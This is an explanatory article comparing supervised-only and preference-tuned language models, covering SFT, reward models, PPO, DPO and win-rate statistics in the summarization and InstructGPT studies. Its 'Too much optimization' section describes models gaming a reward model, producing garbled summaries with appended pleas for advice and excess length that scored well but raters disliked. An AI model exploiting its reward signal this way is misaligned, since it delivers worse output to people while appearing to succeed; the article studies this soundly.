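# Supervised-only versus preference-tuned language models: what the published comparisons show

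## How the two kinds of model are trained and compared

Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference tuning then trains it further, using judgements of which of two or more answers is better. The second stage requires more staff time, data and computing power, and several research groups have published experiments that help show what it adds. Typically, judges compare answers from a model that went through only the first stage with answers from one that went through both. These experiments differ considerably in what they keep the same between the two models, so the same percentage may mean quite different things in different experiments.

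Both kinds of model begin with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model continues the text it is given. Because many web pages are lists of questions, it may follow a question with five more instead of answering it.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT is the same exercise on narrower material. People, or nowadays often a stronger language model, write answers to a set of prompts. These answers are the demonstrations, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each of their tokens, given the prompt and the tokens so far. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

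$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability. A token that already had a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of an online course on training after pretraining, explains that developers usually leave the prompt's own tokens out of the loss, so the model learns how to respond and not how to ask.

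*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the imitation loss does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from trivial ones, such as picking the wrong synonym. The loss also rewards copying sloppy demonstrations along with good ones. Training directly on quality would be preferable, but Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers cannot write a loss function for it, so they collect preferences to stand in for one.

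### Reward models

The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually has three steps: training on demonstrations, training a reward model, and then reinforcement learning. This recipe comes from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. In it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted the method from earlier work on summarization and other narrow tasks.

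After SFT, developers collect comparisons by sampling several answers to the same prompt, mostly from the SFT model, and asking a rater which is best. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine answers at a time, which is efficient because one ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

The comparisons then train a reward model, a language model whose output layer yields a single score instead of a next token. Turning pairs into scores takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 for anything from wine tastings to chess. If the better answer (the "winner") has score $r_w$ and the other has score $r_l$, the model puts the chance that a rater picks the winner at

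$$P(w \succ l) = \sigma(r_w - r_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

and the reward model's loss on that pair is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$.

If one answer scores 2.4 and another 1.4, the gap is 1, and the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. A gap of 2 would give 88%, and a gap of 0 would give 50%. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the first answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. In the second case, training will push the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 2.4 has no meaning by itself.

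The assumption is convenient but not quite true. *Lecture 8* of the same course lists the ways real preferences break it: they change while people are labelling, depend on framing, can be circular on complex questions, and have many dimensions that the method reduces to one number.

### PPO and the KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, developers can train the language model to score well on it. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model receives a prompt with no answer attached and writes one. The reward model scores the whole answer. PPO then adjusts the weights so that answers which did better than expected become more probable, where the expectation comes from a further network, the value model. The changed model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. What training maximizes, averaged over prompts and answers, is

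$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The subtracted term is the KL penalty, named for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It lowers an answer's score if the model makes that answer more probable than the SFT model did, and $\beta$ controls by how much. The penalty is zero for an answer whose probability has not changed. If tuning has made an answer 20 times as probable, its score drops by about 0.3 when $\beta$ is 0.1, because the logarithm of 20 is about 3.

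Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. The second purpose matters a great deal in practice, because a reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and its high scores may be meaningless for text very different from what the raters compared.

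### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and the sampling loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective as PPO and noticed that its ideal solution has an explicit form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take the starting model's probability for each answer ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model), multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it runs over every possible answer. But the equation also works backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the model:

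$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

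Before training, both ratios are 1 and the formula gives the winner an even chance. If training then doubles the probability of the winning answer and halves that of the losing one, the formula gives the winner an 80% chance when $\beta$ is 1, so further training has little left to gain. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the chance is only 53%, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from its starting point, as a small KL penalty does under PPO.

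Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* that the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios. Unlike in SFT, the winning answer can therefore become less probable during training, as long as the losing answer's probability falls faster. Lambert also notes that in most current DPO work the preference labels come from a strong language model, so "preference judgements" are not necessarily human.

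### Choosing the best of several samples

A reward model can also improve answers without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, the SFT model writes N answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. The SFT model's weights don't change, but answering each query takes N times as much generation compute. Best-of-N is a useful check on the reward model because it doesn't use PPO, so PPO's quirks can't affect the results.

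Alternatively, developers can generate the answers in advance (Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more per prompt), keep the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tune the model on them with the ordinary SFT loss. This is usually called rejection sampling. It counts as preference tuning, even though it uses the SFT loss, because preference judgements determine which answers the model trains on. A simpler, related method, which Rafailov and colleagues call Preferred-FT, skips the reward model and fine-tunes on the answers that raters chose. It is a borderline case because the training text is chosen by preference, but the rejected answers are not used in training.

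### Win rates and raters

Most comparisons report a win rate, the share of prompts on which judges prefer one model's answer to a stated opponent's. Ties commonly count as half a win, as in the definition in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026).

A win rate can be interpreted only if we know what the model was compared against, and these studies used different baselines. Stiennon and colleagues compared their models' summaries with summaries that people had written. Ouyang and colleagues used their own largest SFT model, with 175 billion parameters, because it ranked near the middle of the models they tested. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used the answers that raters had preferred in an existing dataset. A 60% win rate would therefore represent a different level of performance in each study.

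A badly chosen opponent also wastes judgements. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran 22 models against each other on 750 prompts, with language models as judges, and found that the strongest beat all of the others on roughly 500 of the prompts. If that model is the common opponent, those 500 prompts don't help rank the other 21. They also calculated how many judgements are needed to tell two models apart, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real difference. If one model truly wins 60% of the comparisons that are not ties, 153 such comparisons are enough. At 55%, 617 are needed, which takes more than 1,000 prompts if about four in ten fail to separate the models. A small win-rate difference measured on a few hundred prompts is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

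Then there are the judges. Papers often report agreement between raters, meaning how often two people who see the same pair choose the same answer. Coin-flipping would produce 50%. Among the raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data, agreement was about 73%, which sounds mediocre until one works out what it implies. Imagine that one answer in each pair really is better and that each rater, independently, spots it with probability $p$. Two raters then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and agreement of 73% corresponds to a $p$ of about 84%. A model with the better answer on every single prompt would still post a win rate of only 84%. (Real raters agree on lopsided pairs and split on close ones, so this is a feel for the scale and no more.)

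High agreement among raters does not show that they are right, because they may share a bias, such as a taste for long answers. Stiennon and colleagues knew of an earlier project in which raters approved of summaries that the researchers themselves thought fairly poor, so they also tracked how often raters agreed with researchers. That check still does not measure whether users got what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters had not written the prompts and could only guess what the people who wrote them had wanted.

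### From two win rates to one

Often a paper reports that model A beat some opponent C at one rate and model B beat C at another, and never has A and B meet. The Bradley-Terry model offers an estimate. Convert each win rate to odds (wins divided by losses), then divide one by the other:

$$\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)} = \frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the win rates of A and B against C. If A wins 70% and B wins 60%, the odds are 2.33 and 1.5, their ratio is 1.56, and A should beat B about 61% of the time. If the rates are 90% and 80%, the ratio is 2.25 and the estimate is 69%. The gap is ten points both times, but near the top of the scale it stands for a larger difference.

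*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) applies the same conversion prompt by prompt, though the exponent in its printed formula has the wrong sign. Its results also allow a check. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, and the observed figure was 72%.

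That is close, and one should not expect the method to do much better. It requires the same prompts and judges in both matches, and applying it to averages over many prompts is already an approximation. Judges can also be inconsistent, favouring A over B, B over C and C over A. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found such cycles most often among models of similar quality, and a model and its preference-tuned version may well be similar in quality. An estimated head-to-head result is a reasonable substitute only where no direct match exists.

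### What changes along with the judgements

Suppose the preference-tuned model wins. What has the experiment shown? That depends on where the loser came from.

An add-on comparison tests a preference-tuned model against the SFT model it started from. The result shows a developer who already has an SFT model whether the extra stage was worth running. It does not show whether the preference judgements caused the improvement, because the preference-tuned model also had more training overall. A replacement comparison applies SFT and preference tuning separately to the same starting model, ideally with equal data or an equal budget. Rafailov and colleagues made such a comparison for summarization by applying DPO, PPO and Preferred-FT to the same model.

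What accompanies the preference judgements in training varies by method. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two main algorithms differ. Fine-tuning on the best samples falls somewhere between them.

| | PPO | DPO | Fine-tuning on the best samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | Pairs, to train a reward model | Pairs, used directly | Pairs, to train a reward model |
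| New prompts | Can include unlabelled ones | Only those with labelled pairs | Can include unlabelled ones |
| Answers in training | The model's own, fresh throughout | A fixed set, from this model or others | The model's own, generated beforehand |
| Extra networks | Reward model, value model, frozen SFT model | Frozen SFT model | Reward model |

Several of these differences occur together in InstructGPT. Its SFT stage used about 13,000 training prompts. The reward model used 33,000, and PPO used another 31,000 with no human labels. The preference-tuned model therefore drew on far more human work and a wider range of requests than the SFT model. The reward model had 6 billion parameters regardless of the size of the model being trained, so the smallest InstructGPT model, at 1.3 billion, was trained with a reward model more than four times its size. The final version of InstructGPT also mixed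 some pretraining text into PPO, which was not done for the SFT model.

PPO also trains the model on its own samples, which SFT does not. In SFT, the model learns only to continue text written by others, but in use it must continue its own text, including any mistakes. Some of PPO's benefit could in principle come from training on the model's own samples, and the raters' preferences may matter less than they seem to.

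The choice of checkpoint (the saved version of the model that is tested) is easy to overlook. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes over the data and picked the final one by its reward-model score. Their "supervised-only" baseline had therefore already benefited a little from preference data, which if anything made it stronger. Other experiments could favor the new method instead, for instance if researchers try 20 settings for it and only one for the baseline.

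### A matched experiment

An experiment to isolate the effect of preference judgements would train several copies of a single SFT checkpoint in different ways. One copy would get preference tuning. Another would get more SFT, using new demonstrations for the same prompts and the same amount of compute. A third would be fine-tuned on randomly chosen samples of the model's own output, to measure the effect of training on its own text without any judgement of quality.

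The most informative branch would be an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Researchers would repeat the preference tuning with the same pairs and the same number of steps, but shuffle which answer in each pair counts as the winner. This would remove the information in the judgements and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. A reward model that has learned noise from the shuffled labels may make the language model worse, which would make the real labels look more useful than they are. Comparing the results with the branch given extra SFT guards against that misreading.

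Each branch should get the same number of trial runs and the same rule for picking a checkpoint. The final judges should have supplied none of the training labels, so that the preference-tuned model has no advantage from having learned their tastes. They should see the answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and the analysis should compare answers of similar length. To detect a 55% win rate, the test needs more than 600 comparisons that do not end in a tie.

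No way of matching the two branches' training data is neutral. Rafailov and colleagues observe that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, so 10,000 comparisons may cost much less than 10,000 demonstrations. Matching the branches by number of labels favours SFT, while matching them by cost gives preference tuning more labels. The two designs could correctly identify different winners.

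## Summarization: a small preference-tuned model against a supervised model ten times larger

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI published one of the earliest human-rated comparisons between the two kinds of model, using summaries of Reddit posts. They reported that a preference-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (1.3B) beat human-written summaries more often than an SFT model ten times its size did. The study was far from a matched experiment, mainly because the SFT models learned from free demonstrations of uneven quality, while the preference-tuned models learned from expensive, carefully checked judgements.

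### The "smart copiers" of 2019

In an earlier study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the same group, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, tuned a 774-million-parameter model on about 60,000 human judgments of which of four summaries was best. On Reddit posts, raters preferred the tuned model to an SFT baseline 97% of the time and to the human-written summaries 96% of the time. But they preferred it only 45% of the time to a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the post.

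The tuned model was mostly copying too. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Copying does help accuracy: when the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 of the tuned model's were accurate, compared with 8 of the SFT model's. But that doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues pointed to the labelling process. They had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying. Copying is very easy to check, so a rater who mainly looked for copied sentences could work fast. The researchers also collected labels continuously while the model trained, so a careless rater's choices could enter the training data before anyone noticed.

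The researchers later measured how often people agreed on the best of four Reddit summaries. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two raters 46%, and a researcher and a rater 38%, where chance would give 25%. This suggests that the raters shared a standard that the researchers did not, although the margins of error are wide enough that the gap between 38% and 46% could be due to chance. In either case, the model with the 97% win rate over SFT was not one the researchers wanted.

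### Better labels, the same Reddit posts

For the 2020 study, the team changed how it collected judgements, sending comparisons out in large batches and retraining between them, which left time to catch bad labels. According to OpenAI's blog post about the study, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than per summary, and answered their questions in a chat room and on video calls. Before reading the original post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are hard to see after reading it. On a test set of summary pairs, where chance agreement would be 50%, raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

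The posts came from TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), a dataset of about 3 million Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts longer than 512 tokens, which left 287,790. For SFT they kept only the 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. About two thirds of these posts are about relationships.

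Stiennon et al. (2020) trained SFT models at 1.3B, 3B, 6.7B and 13B for one pass over summaries written by Reddit users. They then collected 64,832 comparisons, trained reward models on them, and ran PPO on the 1.3B and 6.7B SFT models, each with a reward model of the same size. PPO doesn't need human-written summaries, so it could use the larger set of posts. Each model wrote a million summaries during PPO.

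### 61% against 43%

In the final test, raters compared a model's summary with the Reddit user's own. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for the 1.3B preference-tuned model, 43% for the 13B SFT model (12B according to OpenAI's post), and about 70% for the 6.7B preference-tuned model.

Neither 61% nor 43% is the rate at which the small model beat the large one, but the conversion described earlier gives an estimate:

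$$\frac{0.61/0.39}{0.43/0.57} = \frac{1.56}{0.75} \approx 2.07$$

Odds of 2.07 to 1 correspond to a win rate of about 67%. The estimate assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds, and it could easily be off by several points.

The 13-billion-parameter SFT model won only 43% of comparisons because SFT teaches a model to write like its demonstrations, and here its summaries were judged against the same kind of Reddit-user summaries it was trained to imitate. A model that imitated those users perfectly would tie with them, at 50%. An SFT model can exceed 50%, because Stiennon and colleagues had every model pick its most probable token at each step, which can produce a better summary than the average demonstration. Still, making an SFT model larger mostly improves its imitation, in this case of summaries that were not very good.

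For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues paid experienced annotators to summarize the same kind of post within the same 48-token limit. Human judges preferred these summaries to the ones Reddit users had written 72% of the time, give or take 3 points. Applying the same conversion across the two studies suggests that the 6.7B preference-tuned model would win about 48% of the time against the paid writers. This estimate is rough because different people judged the two comparisons, but it is consistent with OpenAI's statement at the time that its models had probably not reached human level, because the reference summaries were not of the highest possible quality.

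The reward model was also trained on the references, with roughly 28,000 of the comparisons including a Reddit user's summary, by the appendix's label counts. The preference-tuned models therefore benefited from thousands of judgments about when a summary is better than a reference, which is what the final test measured. The SFT models were trained on the references without any indication of which ones were bad.

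### How much of the gain is length

Raters tended to like longer summaries, and the preference-tuned models drifted towards the longest length allowed. To separate length from the rest, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a regression to the raters' choices. It amounts to the Bradley-Terry model with one more term:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(s_A - s_B + \gamma \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

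Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two models, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $\gamma$ measures how much raters reward length. When the summaries are equally long, the last term is zero and the remaining terms give the expected win rate.

Controlling for summary length lowers the 6.7B preference-tuned model's win rate against the reference summaries from about 70% to about 65%. Length explains about a third of the gap between this model and the SFT model of the same size. That share can't be calculated from the five-point drop alone, because the control can also change the SFT model's score.

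It's hard to say whether this correction is too large or too small. It may remove some real improvement, because a 45-token summary can hold more of a post than a 30-token one, and a rater who wants the whole story has good reason to prefer it. But the reward model favored longer summaries more than people did. The team asked raters to improve existing summaries by editing them. When an edit shortened the summary, other raters preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, but the 6.7B reward model scored it higher only about two thirds of the time. When an edit lengthened the summary, both rates were about 89%. Some of the extra length therefore probably came from an error in the reward model rather than from raters' preferences.

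An open reproduction supports the claim that length does not fully explain the advantage of preference tuning. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with Pythia models at 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B, using GPT-3.5 as the judge. PPO beat SFT at every summary length, and the best 6.9B model won nearly 80% of its comparisons with the references. GPT-3.5 may have its own bias toward long summaries, so the 80% is not comparable with the human-rated 70%. Length raises the same question for chat models, which have no 48-token limit.

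### What the raters liked, and whether it carried over to news

Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The preference-tuned models beat the SFT models on all four, with the largest gap on coverage. Raters gave summaries from the 6.7B preference-tuned model a perfect overall score 45% of the time, against 20% for the 6.7B SFT model and 23% for the reference summaries.

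In one example, a woman with two jobs forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other, and so got no shifts that week. The 6.7B SFT model incorrectly wrote that she was scheduled for the wrong week, and its summary received a 3 overall. The preference-tuned model of the same size got the facts right and added that she wanted to redeem herself, and its summary received a 5. The woman's own summary scored a 6.

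Preference tuning did not cause a return to copying. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of neighbouring word pairs in each summary that also appeared, in the same order, in the post. This overlap was 46% for the 6.7B preference-tuned model and 49% for its SFT counterpart. At 1.3B, preference tuning raised it slightly, from 49% to 53%.

The team then had the Reddit-trained models summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without further training. Raters scored the summaries as follows.

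| Summaries of news articles | Average length (characters) | Average overall rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B, SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B, pretrained only, with example summaries in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B, preference-tuned on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B, SFT on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written references | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

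Preference tuning raised the Reddit SFT model's average rating by 0.84 points. Length also explains some of this gain. The average rating rose by an estimated 0.38 points per extra 100 characters for the SFT model and 0.87 for the preference-tuned one. The preference-tuned summaries were 48 characters longer, which would account for between 0.2 and 0.4 points. At least half of the improvement remains, so the model seems to have learned something more general about summarizing from the raters' judgements about Reddit posts.

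On this dataset, raters scored the human references below the article's first three sentences, so the abstract's claim that these summaries are nearly as good as the references is less impressive than it sounds. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher, and found the preference reasonable. Thirteen of the 20 references left out a key fact, often because they had served as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information that was not in the article.

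### Too much optimization

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far a model can be tuned before the reward model's scores stop matching human preferences. They tuned several copies of a model against an earlier 1.3B reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked raters to compare the resulting summaries with the references. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, raters preferred the summaries less often even as the reward model's predicted preference kept rising, and eventually the two were negatively correlated.

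The final 1.3B and 6.7B models ended at KL divergences of 18 and 14 from their SFT versions. A divergence of 18 makes a typical summary about 66 million times as probable as before, but over 40 tokens that is a factor of only about 1.6 per token. The worst model in the test had reached 250, or a factor of about 180 per token for a full-length summary. Given a post about a broken fridge, it wrote: "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The summary continued in this style and ended with a plea for help, as the model's summaries of most posts did. When the team added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts that were not asking for advice, the final 1.3B reward model scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time. PPO had apparently exploited a similar weakness in the earlier reward model to the extreme, which may explain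 the pleas.

Later work gave this curve a formula. To avoid paying for labels, the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true quality gained through reinforcement learning is roughly

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. Quality rises almost in a straight line at first, peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$, and then falls. In these experiments a KL penalty gave no measurable improvement in true quality at a given distance from the starting model, so in practice it did little that stopping earlier would not have done. The same formula fits DPO and its relatives, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), with GPT-4 as the judge. Dropping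 the separate reward model therefore does not remove the problem, and correcting for length did not remove it either.

More comparisons push the peak further out, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Increasing the number of comparisons tenfold from 64,832 would raise its logarithm from about 11 to about 13.4. Ignoring the constants in the formula, that would increase the attainable gain by only about 10%.

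The curve matters for every comparison between SFT and preference tuning because an experiment usually reports only one point on it. Two of Huang and colleagues' 1B runs drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Both achieved higher reward but beat the reference summaries less than 20% of the time. Someone who had trained only those two models might have concluded that preference tuning makes summaries worse.

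### The demonstrations nobody paid for

According to the appendix, the comparison slightly disadvantaged the SFT baselines. The team trained them with 16-bit weights and nearly everything else with more precise 32-bit weights, and forgot to correct this before the human evaluation. They estimate that 32-bit weights would have helped the SFT models less than a 20% increase in size would. Since a tenfold increase had not been enough to close the gap with the preference-tuned model, the difference in precision hardly affects the result.

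The preference-tuned models also had more training and more than twice as many posts, which could explain some of their advantage. The team therefore also tested the 1.3B SFT model with best-of-N, which keeps the sampled summary that the reward model scores highest and involves no further training of the SFT model. At the same average reward, raters found best-of-N and PPO summaries about equally good, although the paper gives no figures for this. Selecting by learned preferences was therefore enough to improve on the SFT model. When the team replaced the reward model with ROUGE, an automatic score for word overlap with the reference, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

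The more serious gap between the two methods is cost. Reddit users wrote the SFT demonstrations for free, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work and much of the researchers' own time. Stiennon and colleagues say in their appendix that a fair test would have spent a similar amount of rater time writing high-quality demonstrations and trained an SFT model on them. This was too expensive, so they left it to future work.

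Spending the same budget on human-written summaries for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) might have changed the result. An SFT model that perfectly imitated paid writers like those Scheurer and colleagues hired would beat the Reddit references 72% of the time, slightly more often than the 6.7B preference-tuned model did. Real models imitate imperfectly, and nobody knows how many good summaries the budget would have bought or how close to 72% they would have brought an SFT model. Later studies have tried to match the data or the budget, but the 2020 result cannot separate the value of preference judgements from the value of paying people to think carefully about summaries.

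## InstructGPT: human ratings of supervised and preference-tuned models

In the summarization study, the demonstrations came free from Reddit, and OpenAI paid only for the judgements. For InstructGPT, it paid the same group of people to write demonstrations and judge outputs, and it moved from a single task to almost anything its customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues reported that raters preferred the preference-tuned model to a 175B SFT model about 73% of the time. Their better-known result is that raters preferred a 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3. GPT-3 had no training on instructions, so that result measures the combined effect of SFT and preference tuning.

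### Raters and prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Before hiring them, it tested how well they spotted sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings. Most of the prompts came from customers using the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models, with an earlier InstructGPT trained only on demonstrations. About 46% were requests for a piece of writing, such as an advert or a short story, 12% were general questions, and 11% were requests for ideas.

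The contractors also wrote prompts, because the project needed instructions before it had a model that could follow them. The proportion of prompts from each of the two sources differs greatly across the three training sets.

| Training set | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, for SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings, for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
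| Unlabelled prompts, for PPO | 0 | 31,144 |

Ouyang and colleagues trained models at 1.3B, 6B and 175B, each in three versions: SFT, PPO, and PPO with some pretraining text mixed in. "InstructGPT" normally means the third. For the final test, they used prompts from customers who had supplied none of the training data and compared each model's outputs with those of the 175B SFT model.

### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

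Plain GPT-3 got the worst ratings. It did better with a prefix of worked examples that prompted it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good prefix, and the reward model's scores decided which one was used. The supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model was rated higher than prompted GPT-3, and the PPO model was rated higher still. Mixing pretraining text into PPO training changed the ratings very little.

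The preprint gives these win rates for InstructGPT, with 95% confidence intervals. FLAN and T0 here are versions of GPT-3 that the team fine-tuned on public datasets.

| Opponent (all 175B) | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with the prefix | 71% ± 4 |
| SFT | 73.4% ± 2 |
| FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
| T0 | 79% ± 4 |

One example in the appendix shows how GPT-3 could lose so badly. The prompt defines "serendipity" and asks for a sentence that uses the word. GPT-3 answered with three new, rather poor definitions, each followed by the same request for a sentence. InstructGPT restated the definition and gave a sentence about a woman called Lori who stumbled on a marketing job.

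The test prompts may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for a model that follows instructions. The team therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

### The 1.3B model and the 175B models

According to the abstract, raters preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the models, gives the same comparison. GPT-3 had received neither SFT nor preference tuning, so the result would be just as consistent with SFT accounting for nearly all of the difference. Readers sometimes mistake it for a win for preference tuning over a much larger supervised model, perhaps because the summarization study did report that a preference-tuned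 model outscored an SFT model ten times its size.

The comparison between the 1.3B InstructGPT model and the 175B SFT model appears only as a point on a graph, which plots each model's win rate against the 175B SFT model, with 50% meaning a tie. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used data from this graph in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They concluded that adding RLHF to an SFT model raised its win rate more than a 130-fold increase in size did. For that to be true, the 1.3B InstructGPT model must lie above the 50% line, so it probably beat the 175B SFT model, or at least matched it. This result is read from a graph and has no exact margin, whereas the 1.3B model's win over GPT-3 is a stated finding.

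### How firm is the 73%?

InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against SFT is somewhat inconsistent with the other win rates. SFT got better ratings than prompted GPT-3, so InstructGPT should have beaten SFT less often, but its win rate against prompted GPT-3 was slightly lower, at 71%. The margins of error overlap, so this difference alone proves little.

The FLAN and T0 results are harder to reconcile. Against the SFT model, FLAN won 29.8% of the time and T0 won 26.8%. Combining these with InstructGPT's 73.4%, by the odds conversion used earlier, gives

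$$\frac{0.734/0.266}{0.298/0.702} = \frac{2.76}{0.42} \approx 6.5$$

or a predicted 87% win rate for InstructGPT over FLAN. The same sum for T0 gives 88%. When raters compared the models directly, InstructGPT won 78% and 79%.

Noisy raters may explain much of the mismatch. If raters agree only 73% of the time, even a model that was always better would win only about 84% of its comparisons, so real win rates level off before they reach the values the formula predicts. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 is already about at this limit. But the 73.4% could also be too high, since the direct matches with FLAN and T0 imply that InstructGPT would beat the SFT model only 58% to 60% of the time.

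In the NeurIPS version, Ouyang and colleagues omitted the 73.4% and the two rates for FLAN and T0 from the introduction but kept the 85% and the 71%. It seems safest to say that raters clearly preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model, at a rate between 60% and the low 70s.

### A million examples of the wrong kind

FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks, such as classifying a text or answering questions about it, rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each collection, and kept the checkpoint from each run that the reward model scored highest. The two checkpoints were each trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times as many as the SFT model's 12,725 demonstrations.

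Raters preferred the SFT model to the FLAN and T0 models, which did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the prefix. More training examples would probably not have helped, since FLAN's reward-model score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

Public datasets tend to contain tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as classification and question answering. These two made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Supervised training can therefore give very different results depending on whether the demonstrations resemble the requests the model will get. This also matters for the SFT baseline, because contractors wrote 89% of its prompts and customers only 11%.

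### Raters who had supplied no training data

The same contractors produced the training data and judged the final models, so InstructGPT might have learned their personal tastes. To test for this, OpenAI hired a second group from the same two companies without giving them a screening test. These held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. They agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the first group.

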